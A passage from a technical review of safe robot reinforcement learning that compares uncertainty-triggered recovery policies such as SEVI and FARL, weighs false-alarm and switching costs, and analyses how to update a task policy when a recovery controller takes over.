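However, Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, showed that this kind of training does not uniquely determine the four numbers. For a given $m$ and $\alpha$, the fit to the data depends on the other two only through $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$. With $\alpha=2$, the pairs $\nu=1,\ \beta=0.3$ and $\nu=0.25,\ \beta=0.12$ fit equally well, but the first gives an uncertainty of 0.30 and the second 0.48. The penalty doesn't resolve this ambiguity. In their experiments, $\nu$ mostly reflected how quickly the network had learned each region, with low evidence where it learned slowly. They call the method a heuristic that gives decent results in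 practice, and say that only relative changes in its epistemic uncertainty are meaningful. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) cites this work and suggests that the method's success is probably an artefact of optimisation.

Shithil and Liu did test relative changes in uncertainty. They trained the critic on 20, 100 and 200 recordings of the arm getting stuck between two ports, then measured its uncertainty on 50 further recordings of the same failure. The uncertainty fell with each increase in data. This is good evidence that the estimate can show which of two regions is better covered by the training data. A fixed threshold also requires a value of 0.45 to mean much the same thing everywhere the robot goes.

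### The two-threshold rule

The recovery policy takes over when either quantity is too high:

$$\hat{Q}_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\ge\tau_{\text{risk}}\quad\text{or}\quad\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}(s,a)\ge\tau_{\text{epi}}$$

For the USB task described below, the thresholds are 0.65 and 0.45. In the worked example, the robot would execute the action when $\nu=2$ and hand over when $\nu=0.5$, although the predicted risk is 0.20 in both cases. The second test ignores how low the risk is. An action with a predicted risk of 0.02 and an uncertainty of 0.5 triggers a hand-over, even though one standard deviation either way gives a range of only 0.01 to 0.04. Handing over makes sense if the critic's whole distribution is unreliable where data is sparse, but seems too cautious otherwise.

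The risk discount factor is 0.99, so if the critic were perfect, a violation that was certain to happen would trigger the USB switch about 40 steps ahead, or four seconds at the arm's ten decisions per second. Recovery RL's settings gave two to six steps of warning.

To train the recovery policy, operators steered the robot by remote control from near-failures back to safety, 150 times for each simulated task and 200 times on the real arm. Before the task policy started practising, the recovery policy learned from these recordings. Its reward was the negative of the predicted risk, and an added term kept it close to the demonstrated movements.

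The recovery policy's reward leaves out uncertainty, so it doesn't train the policy to return to familiar states when an unfamiliar one triggers the switch. The policy's demonstrations all start near known kinds of failure and may contain nothing similar to the unfamiliar state. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) avoid this mismatch in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* by training their recovery policy to stay away from high uncertainty as well as known failures.

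### Fewer accidents, and no recovery count

Shithil and Liu tested *SEVI* on two simulated tasks and one real one. In the first simulated task, the robot pulls the middle block out of a stack of three without letting the top one fall. In the second, it carries a nut to a peg, and dropping or jamming the nut counts as a violation. In the real task, a Franka arm inserts a USB plug while avoiding parts of a motherboard and limiting its contact force.

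Each method was trained with five seeds per simulated task, and each final policy made 20 test attempts. On the real arm, each method was trained in three separate three-hour sessions, and each final policy made 50 attempts. The main baseline combines an ordinary single-number critic with the same recovery policy, so the comparison isolates the decision to intervene. Each table cell gives the final success rate, followed by the average number of unsafe events during training.

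| What triggers recovery | Block | Nut | USB plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no recovery policy) | 0.67 / 270 | 0.52 / 450 | 0.71 / 56 |
| Risk, ordinary critic (baseline) | 0.75 / 220 | 0.61 / 358 | 0.68 / 35 |
| Risk, evidential critic | 0.77 / 234 | 0.63 / 360 | 0.66 / 32 |
| Risk or uncertainty, evidential critic | 0.81 / 154 | 0.67 / 310 | 0.83 / 15 |

Unsafe events fell by 30%, 13% and 57% compared with the baseline. On the real arm, they occurred once every 12 minutes instead of once every five. There were only three sessions, but the gap of 20 events is large compared with the standard deviations of 4 and 3.

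The evidential critic has no clear advantage when it uses risk alone, so the improvement comes from adding the uncertainty test. Across the three tasks, the rule that combines risk and uncertainty also had 31% fewer unsafe events than a switch that used only uncertainty.

Some of the benefit could come simply from intervening more, because adding an "or" condition without changing the risk threshold can only make the switch fire more often. Higher task success is evidence that caution does not explain all of the benefit. But in separate detection tests, the combined rule raised fewer false alarms than the risk-only version in all six conditions, which is impossible if both used the same critic and risk threshold. The thresholds probably differed, but *SEVI* lists only one pair of thresholds per task.

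Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many interventions ended in safety, so this system has no published recovery rate. The intervention rate is shown only as a curve from one hardware session, in which it fell as the task policy improved. A further experiment on the arm treated recovery after hitting something and recovery after getting stuck separately, but again counted only unsafe events. Adding the uncertainty test cut these from 32 to 16 in the collision case and from 33 to 15 in the stuck case.

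### What the critic misses

Shithil and Liu tested detection separately from learning. They altered some test scenes by moving cameras and blocks in simulation, and by adding new objects and rearranging cables around the real USB port. They compared the evidential critic with two common ways to estimate uncertainty, dropout and an ensemble. Dropout ran one network ten times with random parts switched off, and the ensemble ran five separately trained networks. Both methods measure uncertainty by how much the outputs disagree. The table gives the share of unsafe trajectories caught, then the share of safe trajectories left alone.

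| Critic | Block | Nut | USB plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, changed scenes | 61% / 71% | 38% / 59% | 51% / 65% |
| Dropout, changed scenes | 54% / 84% | 55% / 54% | 40% / 77% |
| Ensemble, changed scenes | 63% / 85% | 34% / 85% | 43% / 85% |
| Evidential, changed scenes | 73% / 88% | 48% / 83% | 57% / 91% |
| Evidential, familiar scenes | 92% / 94% | 66% / 83% | 82% / 86% |

The evidential critic has the best overall balance, but out of distribution it misses 43% of unsafe USB trajectories and 52% of unsafe nut trajectories. Dropout catches more of the unsafe nut trajectories but also flags almost half of the safe trajectories.

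The alarm stayed off in 91% of the safe runs in changed USB scenes, which is more troubling than it looks because those scenes were far from the training data. Shithil and Liu measured this distance using the critic's own internal features and got values above 8.5, compared with an average of about 1.2 for familiar scenes. If the uncertainty estimate measured unfamiliarity, it should have flagged nearly all of these runs, safe or not. Leaving the alarm off lets the robot keep working, but it also means that the uncertainty test often misses the unfamiliar scenes it is meant to detect, even where a simple distance measure would have flagged them. The drop from 35 unsafe events to 15 comes from training sessions without these deliberate changes, so it doesn't show how well the system would protect a robot in a changed scene.

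Some prediction errors do not raise the uncertainty estimate. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) drove a simulated car onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement within an ensemble of networks stayed below its alarm threshold until the car crashed, because all the networks made the same wrong prediction. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that such disagreement can shrink while a world model's real error grows. The evidential critic works differently, but it would also miss a slippery patch that looks like ordinary floor. Cao and Bansal's own method compares each prediction with what the camera then shows. On the slippery patch, this error rose sharply in time for the car to steer away.

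The evidential critic is also faster than dropout or the ensemble. On the real arm, it took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2.4 for the ordinary critic, 4.2 for dropout and 8.2 for the ensemble. All four would have been fast enough for ten decisions per second, which allows 100 milliseconds for each. The saving would matter for a faster controller or a weaker computer. The evidential critic's earlier alarm is more useful here. It came after 26% of the 12-second episode on average, compared with 37% for the ensemble, or about 1.3 seconds earlier.

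### The price of a false alarm

On familiar USB scenes, the evidential critic catches 82% of unsafe trajectories and wrongly flags 14% of safe ones. If 10 of 100 trajectories would end in a violation, the critic flags about 8 of them and about 13 of the other 90, so roughly 60% of its alarms are false. If the recovery policy failed after half of the true alarms and none of the false ones, its recovery rate across all alarms would still be about 80%.

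A similar problem arises in driving. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) sorted 113,000 simulated episodes by the policy's uncertainty. The failure rate rose from 1.01% in the least uncertain tenth to 14.96% in the most uncertain. But a switch that fired in every episode in the most uncertain tenth would still raise nearly six false alarms for every correct one.

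False alarms cost time and can stop the task altogether. Seo and colleagues measured this over 1,000 starting positions in their own simulated version of the block task:

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and epistemic uncertainty | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 18% | 28% | 51% |

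The filter based on total uncertainty also intervenes in response to ordinary randomness, because total uncertainty includes aleatoric uncertainty. It had the fewest failures, but the robot completed the task safely in only 54% of attempts, less often than with no filter (58%). Even the better filter, which used only epistemic uncertainty, overrode the task policy in more than a third of all steps. When Cao and Bansal tried that filter on another simulated arm and disturbed its world model, it failed less often than any other method they tested, but it intervened so persistently that the arm often stalled.

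*Centaur* (2025) found much the same with a driving model that switched to a cautious fallback path whenever its uncertainty was high. The fallback lowered the driving score with every uncertainty measure tested. The measure that best identified failures triggered the fallback most often, and so produced a lower score than a less accurate measure.

### Switching back and forth

*SEVI* uses the same thresholds for taking control and giving it back. Suppose the USB plug is slightly misaligned and the task policy proposes a push with a predicted risk of 0.66. The recovery policy backs the arm away a little. The next proposal scores 0.64, so the task policy pushes forward again and the risk returns to 0.66. The arm can rock back and forth until the episode ends, with no violation but no progress. Shithil and Liu list as a limitation that repeated switching can occur early in training, but they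 do not count the switches.

Measurement noise can cause the same switching even when the system hasn't crossed the boundary. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a robotics tutorial, calls this chattering and describes the usual remedies: changing behaviour only when the alternative is better by some margin, smoothing the commands over time, or setting different thresholds for entering and leaving a behaviour. In the block-pushing task it cites, success stayed between 94% and 100% across a range of margin and smoothing settings, so the exact values weren't critical.

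With separate thresholds for taking and returning control, the recovery policy for the USB plug might take over at a risk of 0.65 but return control only below 0.40, which would give the task policy a better position for its next attempt. In *LazyDAgger* (2021), Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues used this idea for hand-overs between a robot and a supervisor, along with some noise in the supervisor's actions. They cut the number of switches by an average of 60% on three simulated tasks, and by 60% with a real robot that handled fabric. Their robot could compare its own proposals with the supervisor's actions to judge when it was ready to resume, whereas a robot that recovers alone has to rely on the same critic that triggered the recovery.

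Another option is to replace the hard switch with a smooth filter, which corrects each action only as much as it estimates is necessary. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) tested both on a real arm lifting an open bag of sweets, with 60 trials per method. Without a filter, the arm spilled the sweets in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. The hard switch prevented every spill, but the arm stalled in 62% of trials and success stayed at 38%. The smooth filter also prevented every spill and raised success to 80%.

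The smooth filter needed a critic whose values change gradually as danger approaches. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the critic on safe-or-failed labels, its values jumped at the boundary, and the smooth filter stalled as often as the hard switch. Critics trained on a 0-or-1 cost could have a similar problem, although discounting spreads the risk over the steps before a violation.

### Where to set the thresholds

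Shithil and Liu set both thresholds once per task, using 50 successful and 50 failed recordings, and kept them fixed during training. When they changed both thresholds by 20%, final success changed by less than 8% on the block task, 9% on the nut task and 5% on the USB task. In the two simulated tasks, the change could be as large as the gain over the baseline, which was six percentage points in each. *SEVI* does not report how the number of unsafe events changed, which matters more for a safety threshold.

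Setting a safety filter's uncertainty threshold slightly too high can do far more harm than setting it slightly too low. When Seo and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.3 on a simulated car, the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised fell from 95% to 43%. Lowering it by the same amount left that share almost unchanged, at 96%, but the share of safe states wrongly flagged as unsafe rose from 7% to 15%.

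Shithil and Liu claim no formal guarantee, because both the critic and the recovery policy learn from limited data. Conformal prediction can provide a guarantee, but only on the rate of false alarms. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) applies it to a two-armed robot. The method records the highest warning score in each of many normal runs, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, say 5%, would exceed it. A new normal run has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, as long as it comes from the same conditions. The method needs no recordings of failures, but without them it can't guarantee a limit on how many failures go undetected.

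Even the limit on false alarms weakens once conditions drift, as when parts wear or a sensor shifts. A recovery system also causes some of this drift. Cao and Bansal point out that if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions, every intervention can take the robot outside the conditions the guarantee covers.

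## Learning the corrective movement from demonstrations

After detecting danger, a robot still needs a corrective movement to get out of it, and in some of Recovery RL's tasks this movement was the weak point. Recovery RL derived the movement from its own risk estimates, but a robot can instead learn it from demonstrations by a person or a script. Li and colleagues built Failure-Aware RL (FARL) on this idea.

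FARL starts with a robot that has learned from recordings to do its task moderately well. The robot then improves by practising, and FARL aims to avoid failures during practice that a person would have to put right, such as a broken glass or a ball that has rolled out of reach.

### Three sets of recordings

FARL uses three kinds of demonstration. Task demonstrations show successful attempts and train the task policy. Recovery demonstrations start near a failure, show how to avoid or escape it, and train the recovery policy. Failure demonstrations continue until a failure occurs and, together with the task demonstrations, train a world model to predict violations.

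For each simulated task, Li and colleagues used 20 runs of a moderately skilled controller, 120 scripted recoveries, and between 20,000 and 200,000 steps of failing runs. They produced the failing runs by adding noise to the pre-trained task policy's commands. The noise imitates the robot's later exploration, so the world model learns from the kinds of failure the robot is likely to cause then.

The recovery policy first copies the demonstrated movements, then improves through reinforcement learning on recorded data. Li and colleagues then freeze both the recovery policy and the world model. They had little failure data to keep updating the recovery policy with, and they say that freezing it made practice on the real robot safer, though they give no figures. But neither part can adapt if the improving task policy takes the robot into situations that the recordings don't cover.

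In FARL, only the task policy keeps learning, using proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. When the recovery policy steps in, FARL trains the task policy on the recovery policy's action, whereas Recovery RL trains it on the action the task policy had proposed.

### Predicting a few steps ahead

Before the robot executes an action, the world model predicts where it would lead:

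1. An encoder compresses the current state into a short list of numbers, $z$.
2. One part of the model estimates whether the proposed action violates a constraint.
3. Another part predicts the compressed state that follows.
4. A decoder turns this prediction back into an ordinary state, from which the task policy chooses its next action.

The model repeats the last three steps until it has looked $H$ steps ahead, then adds up the predicted costs:

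$$\hat{C}_H=\sum_{i=t}^{t+H}\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,i-t}\;C_\theta(z_i,a_i)$$

If the sum exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, a predicted cost of 0.8 four steps ahead adds $0.9^4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.52$ to the sum, enough to exceed a threshold of 0.4. A violation more than $H$ steps away adds nothing, so $H$ must be at least as long as the robot needs to stop or back away.

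Unlike Recovery RL's critic, FARL's forecast assumes that the task policy stays in control. FARL can therefore intervene in states where switching to the recovery policy later would still have worked.

### FailureBench

Li and colleagues tested FARL on FailureBench, four tasks they adapted from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. In Bounded Push, the arm pushes a puck to a target without pushing it out of the workspace. In Bounded Soccer, it hits a ball into a goal without letting the ball roll over the boundary. In Fragile Push Wall, it pushes a fragile object to a target behind a wall without letting the object touch the wall. In Obstructed Push, it must get an object past a vase.

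The baseline, Uni-O4, uses the same learning method without the world model or the recovery policy. In a million steps of practice, FARL had 43.6% fewer failed episodes than Uni-O4 on average, and up to 65.8% fewer on a single task. These counts exclude the failures that Li and colleagues generated beforehand to train the world model, which came from recordings 2–20% as long as the practice. FARL's final returns were similar to Uni-O4's or higher.

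In Fragile Push Wall, FARL still failed in 3,393 episodes over a million steps. At the real arm's rate of about five decisions per second, those steps would take 56 hours, so FARL would fail about once a minute.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the same initial policy with three standard safe-learning methods, including a Lagrangian one. In Bounded Push, none of these averaged a return above 421, compared with 4,594 for FARL. Li and colleagues report an average advantage of over 800% for FARL, but this percentage means little because some of the other methods' returns were negative. The comparison covers only returns, so it doesn't show which method failed more often.

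### Replacing the world model or the recovery policy

Two further experiments each replaced one part of FARL. The first used a critic like Recovery RL's instead of the world model, and the second used a planner instead of the learned recovery policy to choose recovery actions. The table shows the average number of failed episodes.

| Task | FARL | Recovery RL's critic | Planned recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
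| Bounded Push | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Bounded Soccer | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Fragile Push Wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Obstructed Push | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

FARL did best on every task, but the evidence is stronger for some tasks than others. In Obstructed Push, the standard deviation of its results between runs was 711, far larger than its lead over either alternative. The clearest difference is in Bounded Soccer, where the critic led to 92% more failures than FARL and the planner to 130% more. The ball keeps rolling after the arm touches it, so a small error in the kick can cause a failure several steps later.

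One likely reason for the world model's advantage is that its forecasts reflect the current task policy. The model predicts how objects move, which doesn't change during practice, and combines this with the actions the current policy would take. A critic's estimate becomes outdated as the task policy changes, unless the critic keeps learning.

FARL's result for planning conflicts with Recovery RL's experiments, in which planning was much better than a learned recovery policy at extracting a block. However, the planners had different goals. Recovery RL's looked for the lowest risk, while FARL's discarded sequences above the risk threshold and then chose the one with the highest predicted reward. Choosing by reward can keep the robot close to danger, where a small prediction error matters most. The learned policies also differed, since Recovery RL's had no demonstrations of successful recovery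 to copy. FARL's experiment therefore supports recovery learned from demonstrations over a planner that maximizes reward within a risk limit, but it doesn't show how a planner that only minimized risk would have done.

### Fifty episodes on a real arm

Li and colleagues then trained a Franka arm on three tasks for 50 episodes each. In the first, it pushed an object past a wall. They treated the object as fragile and counted any contact with the wall as breakage. In the second, it pushed an object while a person moved a decorative flower into its path at random. In the third, it kicked a ball across uneven artificial turf.

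FARL reduced failures by 73.1% on average, measured by the number of steps at which the robot was in a failure. The simulation results are measured by failed episodes instead. An object that rests against the wall for ten steps counts as ten failures, so some of the reduction could come from shorter failures rather than fewer.

The paper also reports an 11.3% improvement in performance. The average returns before and after practice show what this means:

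| Task | Baseline, before | Baseline, after | FARL, before | FARL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile Push Wall | 343 | 369 | 350 | 364 |
| Disturbed Push | 263 | 308 | 321 | 385 |
| Bounded Soccer | 513 | 616 | 579 | 639 |

The 11.3% is FARL's average gain from practice, and the baseline's gain, calculated the same way, was 15.0%. FARL's final returns averaged 9% higher than the baseline's, though they were slightly lower in Fragile Push Wall. But its initial returns were already 12% higher, which may be chance, since initial returns had standard deviations of 121 to 150. These results suggest that FARL avoided failures with little or no loss of performance, but they don't show that it learned the tasks better than the baseline did.

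Each of the three kinds of demonstration took 10 to 20 minutes of remote control per task, for a total of 30 to 60 minutes. The baseline also needs task demonstrations, so the safety system adds about 20 to 40 minutes.

Part of that time goes into causing failures on purpose. Li and colleagues recorded 40 to 80 runs, apparently of each kind. Training lasts only 50 episodes, so a learner without protection can fail in at most 50, and the staged failures may outnumber the ones that FARL prevents. Staged failures are easier to control than accidental ones, though, and a longer training run would provide more practice for the same number of them.

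### What the theorem assumes

Li and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why FARL should improve performance as well as safety. It concerns the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward the action is expected to bring than the task policy's average choice in the same state. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The task policy sometimes proposes risky actions.
- The recovery policy's action is safe with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$.
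- The average safe action has an advantage at least $\delta$ higher than the average risky action.

If $p_{\text{risk}}$ is the probability that the task policy proposes a risky action, the theorem concludes that FARL's improvement exceeds the baseline's by at least

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{risk}}]\cdot\delta\cdot(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}})-O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}}),$$

where the last term is a loss that shrinks as recovery becomes more reliable.

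Most of this conclusion follows directly from the assumptions. If safe actions earn more reward and the recovery policy almost always chooses safe actions, replacing risky actions with recovery actions should increase reward. The first assumption is plausible in tasks where a failure ends the episode and forfeits all later reward, but less so in tasks where the quickest route to the target passes close to the wall and usually succeeds.

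The assumptions also leave a gap, because a safe recovery action can still be bad for the task. Suppose the task policy is equally likely to propose three actions. Going around the obstacle is safe and has an advantage of +5, backing away is safe and has −3, and going straight ahead is risky and has −2. The average safe action has an advantage of +1, so $\delta$ is 3. If the recovery policy always backs away, it is safe and all three assumptions hold. By the theorem, the benefit should be at least $\tfrac{1}{3}\times 3=1$, but replacing −2 with −3 a third of the time lowers the average advantage by $\tfrac{1}{3}$. The proof needs a further assumption, that the recovery policy's actions are about as good for the task as the average safe action.

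The theorem also uses a weak baseline, the average advantage of the task policy's own actions. This average is zero by definition, so the comparison is with a policy that learns nothing from practice. The bound applies only to the actions that the robot executes, and doesn't show that the task policy learns more from them. Li and colleagues don't measure $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$, so FARL has no published recovery rate either.

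### Small corrections before a takeover

FARL either executes the proposed action or hands over control completely. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026), a master's thesis, adds an intermediate option. The system leaves a trained task policy unchanged and checks each action before the robot executes it. At moderate risk, it searches for a similar action with a lower predicted risk of collision. If the robot is very close to an obstacle and the risk is high, a recovery policy takes over.

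This recovery policy needs no human demonstrations of recovery. It learns partly from the critic and partly by copying a simple geometric rule, moving away from the nearest obstacle. The rule requires accurate distances to obstacles, which the simulator supplies. Chen and Nan did not test the system on a real robot.

In 100 simulated runs of a Panda arm reaching past an obstacle, the system cut the share of runs with a collision from 70% to 0%. The arm always completed the task, but took 11% more steps. The thesis reports an average closest approach of 13.2 mm but counts anything within 20 mm as a collision, which is hard to reconcile with zero collisions. In a Meta-World task in which the arm carries an object over a wall, the share of runs with a collision fell from 94% to 13%. Task success rose from 90% to 95%, because the unprotected arm sometimes got stuck against the wall until time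 ran out.

Recovery alone completed the Meta-World task as often as recovery combined with small corrections, but only 108 of its 150 runs were free of collisions, compared with 130 for the combination. The corrections also reduced recovery steps from 12.6 to 10.8 per run. Chen and Nan's version of Recovery RL did much worse. At the threshold used in training, it collided in only 6% of runs but never completed the task. At a higher threshold, it completed the task in 92% of runs but collided in 97%. All the robot-arm results come from a single training run per method, so they don't show how much the outcome depends on chance in training.

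Chen and Nan also point out that a critic that keeps learning while the system intervenes may learn to rate dangerous states as safe. If interventions prevent most collisions, the new data contain many dangerous states that were not followed by a collision. They compare this to medical records in which the sickest patients receive an effective treatment, which makes their illness look harmless.

### Large robot models that start from a failure

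Vision-language-action models are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They mostly learn by copying successful demonstrations, so their training data contains few missed grasps or toppled cups. Tests of their recovery usually begin after something has gone wrong, so they don't measure how well the models prevent failures.

Without special training, these models rarely recover from errors. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) trained four policies on ordinary demonstrations for a low-cost physical robot arm and counted how often each recovered after an error. π0.5 recovered in 8 of 26 cases, Wall-X in 8 of 39, SmolVLA in 1 of 31, and ACT, a simpler imitation learner, in 2 of 31. Six of π0.5's eight recoveries came from a single task, packing snacks into a box.

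Demonstrations of recovery improved recovery rates only slightly in *LIBERO-RECOVER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper collected 2,178 situations in which robot models had failed in simulation, and counted a recovery if the model could still complete the original task from there. For training, four operators recorded 3,184 recoveries from other failures. Adding these to the ordinary training data raised the recovery rate from 17.8% to 21.2% for one model, GR00T, and from 23.0% to 25.4% for another, OpenVLA-OFT. (The paper's text gives OpenVLA-OFT's starting rate as 20.8%, but its results for the four groups of tasks average 23.0%.) Success on the ordinary tasks changed by less than one percentage point.

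Giving OpenVLA-OFT an image of the scene at the start of the task raised its recovery rate to 26.8%, more than the demonstrations did. This suggests that the model often had trouble identifying what had changed, although the same image raised GR00T's rate only to 18.9%. The hardest failures to recover from were those that left an obstacle, such as an object unrelated to the task. No model recovered from more than 12.4% of these in any group of tasks.

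In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated the ability to make a correction from the choice of when to make it. They trained two versions of the same model on identical demonstrations of correction, but gave only one a monitor, which compared the positions of the gripper, the object and the target and selected the correction to make. With the model π0, the monitor raised the recovery rate from 38.8% to 57.2% after simple errors and from 15.8% to 21.2% after harder ones, such as a toppled object. A recovery only had to restore a workable scene, which is easier than completing the task.

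The choice of failures to demonstrate also mattered. *FailSafe* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2025) generated training examples by disturbing successful runs at random. When Xiao and colleagues instead modelled the disturbances on the robot's own failed runs, π0's average success on five simulated tasks was 56.6%, compared with 44.4% for random disturbances. This supports Li and colleagues' decision to collect failures that resemble the robot's own exploration.

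Some corrections are also physically difficult. In *FLARE*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 20 human demonstrations for each of four "reset" skills and automatically varied them to expand each set to 500. In simulation, the robot reset a coffee machine's lid in 84% of attempts and a T-shaped block in 88%, but a coffee pod in only 24% and a U-shaped block in 20%. The robot often had to pick up the pod, turn it and set it upright, which was hard to do with its hand. Across four versions of the coffee and assembly tasks, the reset skills raised average task success from 70.0% to 73.5% when a language model chose which skill to use, and to 80.5% when a person chose. Much of the possible benefit therefore depended on choosing the right skill.

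Among these systems, the most similar to FARL is the one Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested on real two-armed robots in *Recova*. It also has separate task and recovery policies, but both keep learning. A language-model agent first practises failures and corrections in a simulated copy of the workstation. On the real robots, a person demonstrates a recovery whenever the system has none that works, and the recovery policy later trains on that recording. Turning on the recovery skills raised task success from 62 to 70 of 80 trials. In one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight episodes in the first round of training and in none of seven in the fourth. The paper doesn't report what share of recovery attempts succeeded.

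The system checks for problems every ten seconds and typically takes another 4.5 seconds to decide whether to intervene. This is fast enough to free a ring stuck on a peg but much too slow to catch a glass tipping over.

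## Training the task policy while another controller keeps taking over

When a recovery policy takes over, it changes the data that the task policy learns from. Suppose a robot arm is two steps away from putting a cup down next to a glass. At the first step, the task policy proposes moving right, into the glass, but the recovery policy moves the arm left instead. At the second step, the task policy proposes lowering the cup, the arm does so, and the episode earns a reward of 1.

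Many learning algorithms make an action more likely if a high reward follows it. Suppose the task policy chooses to move a cup right, which would break a glass, but another controller moves it left instead. The task policy then lowers the cup and receives a high reward. The algorithm can safely credit the policy for lowering the cup, but crediting the first step causes problems. If it credits "right", it reinforces a movement that would have broken the glass. If it credits "left", it reinforces a sensible movement, but the usual update formula is wrong for actions the task policy did not choose.

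### Off-policy and on-policy learning

Recovery RL's relabelling suits off-policy algorithms, which estimate the value of each action from what followed it, whichever controller was acting. Storing the executed action is also valid for these algorithms, because that action did produce the recorded result. *UniIntervene++* describes HIL-SERL, a system that stores human corrections to a robot this way.

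On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), assume that the current policy chose the actions in the data they learn from. FARL breaks this assumption by using PPO to train its task policy on recovery actions. In *SafeExplorer* (July 2026), Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues argue that relabelling also biases on-policy updates. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests using the proposed action for on-policy learning and the executed action for off-policy learning. *FAITH* (2026) follows that advice, using PPO with proposed actions while a safety filter corrects them.

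The survey's advice is sounder, at least for a basic policy-gradient method. In *SafeExplorer*, the state alone triggers a takeover, so the task policy's proposal has no effect on what happens next. Proposals of "right" and "left" in the same state lead to the same average reward, and over many episodes their effects on the policy cancel out. Storing them adds noise but no bias. In Recovery RL, SEVI and FARL, the proposed action can trigger the takeover. The proposal then affects the outcome, so crediting it with that outcome teaches the task policy which proposals work. The bias comes from treating the recovery policy's action as the task policy's own.

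Even an unbiased update can do little to improve the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called action aliasing. A filter can replace many different unsafe proposals with the same safe action, so they all earn the same reward, and the reward doesn't indicate which proposal was closest to being safe. A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. Aliasing should be at least as severe with a recovery policy, whose action usually doesn't depend on the proposal.

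### Leaving recovery actions out of the update

*SafeExplorer* avoids the question of which action to credit by leaving recovery steps out of the policy update. The designer defines a safe region $\mathcal{R}$, such as all positions in which a walking robot is nearly upright. The task policy $\pi_\theta$ acts inside the region and the recovery policy $\pi^{\text{rec}}$ acts outside it. The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ is then

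$$p(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal{R}}\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\prod_{t:\,s_t\notin\mathcal{R}}\pi^{\text{rec}}(a_t|s_t)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the task policy's network and $P$ for the physics. To find out how a change in $\theta$ would affect the expected return, one takes the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and differentiates each term. The starting state and the physics don't depend on $\theta$. Neither does the recovery policy, which stays fixed during training, so its term has a derivative of zero. This leaves

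$$\nabla_\theta J^{\text{mix}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal{R}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\Big)\,r(\tau)\Big],$$

where $J^{\text{mix}}$ is the expected return of the composite policy and $r(\tau)$ is the return of the episode. The return still includes everything that happens after a takeover. If the task policy steers the robot out of the safe region and the recovery fails, the steps that led there get the blame.

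The derivation requires the takeover to depend only on the state. If it also depends on the proposed action, the chance of a takeover depends on $\theta$ and the result no longer holds, as Daneshmand and colleagues point out. The mask would therefore be biased if used with the switches in Recovery RL, SEVI and FARL, which depend on the proposed action.

Importance sampling is a more familiar correction for data from another controller. It weights each step by the task policy's probability of choosing the action divided by the other controller's probability, so probabilities of 10% and 50% give a weight of 0.2. Robot actions are continuous, so the calculation uses probability densities instead. But a deterministic recovery policy always chooses one exact action in a given state, so it has no density. The ratio is then undefined, and capping large weights doesn't help.

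Daneshmand and colleagues also tested a recovery policy with some randomness, so that the importance-sampling ratio exists. The variance of the importance-sampling update reached about ten trillion times that of the masked update, because the task and recovery policies choose such different actions. With the importance weights capped at 10, final reward on one simulated robot was 40% lower than with masking. It was 7% lower on a second robot and about the same on a third.

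### Learning from the recovery policy

With the mask, the task policy gets no learning signal in states where another controller acts, so it can remain unreliable in those states. *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) notes this drawback for a similar method.

*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) describes an earlier attempt to teach the task policy how to behave near danger. The system, TU-Recovery, first trains a recovery policy without reference to any task, then trains the task policy. In a simulated navigation task, the robot sometimes bounced back and forth in front of an obstacle, as in Recovery RL's Maze task. Wang, Yuan and Ren call this the "adversarial phenomenon" and found that it could continue even after both policies had finished learning.

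Wang and colleagues added a bonus to the task reward:

$$b=\alpha\, f(Q_{\text{risk}})\;\langle a_{\text{task}},a_{\text{rec}}\rangle$$

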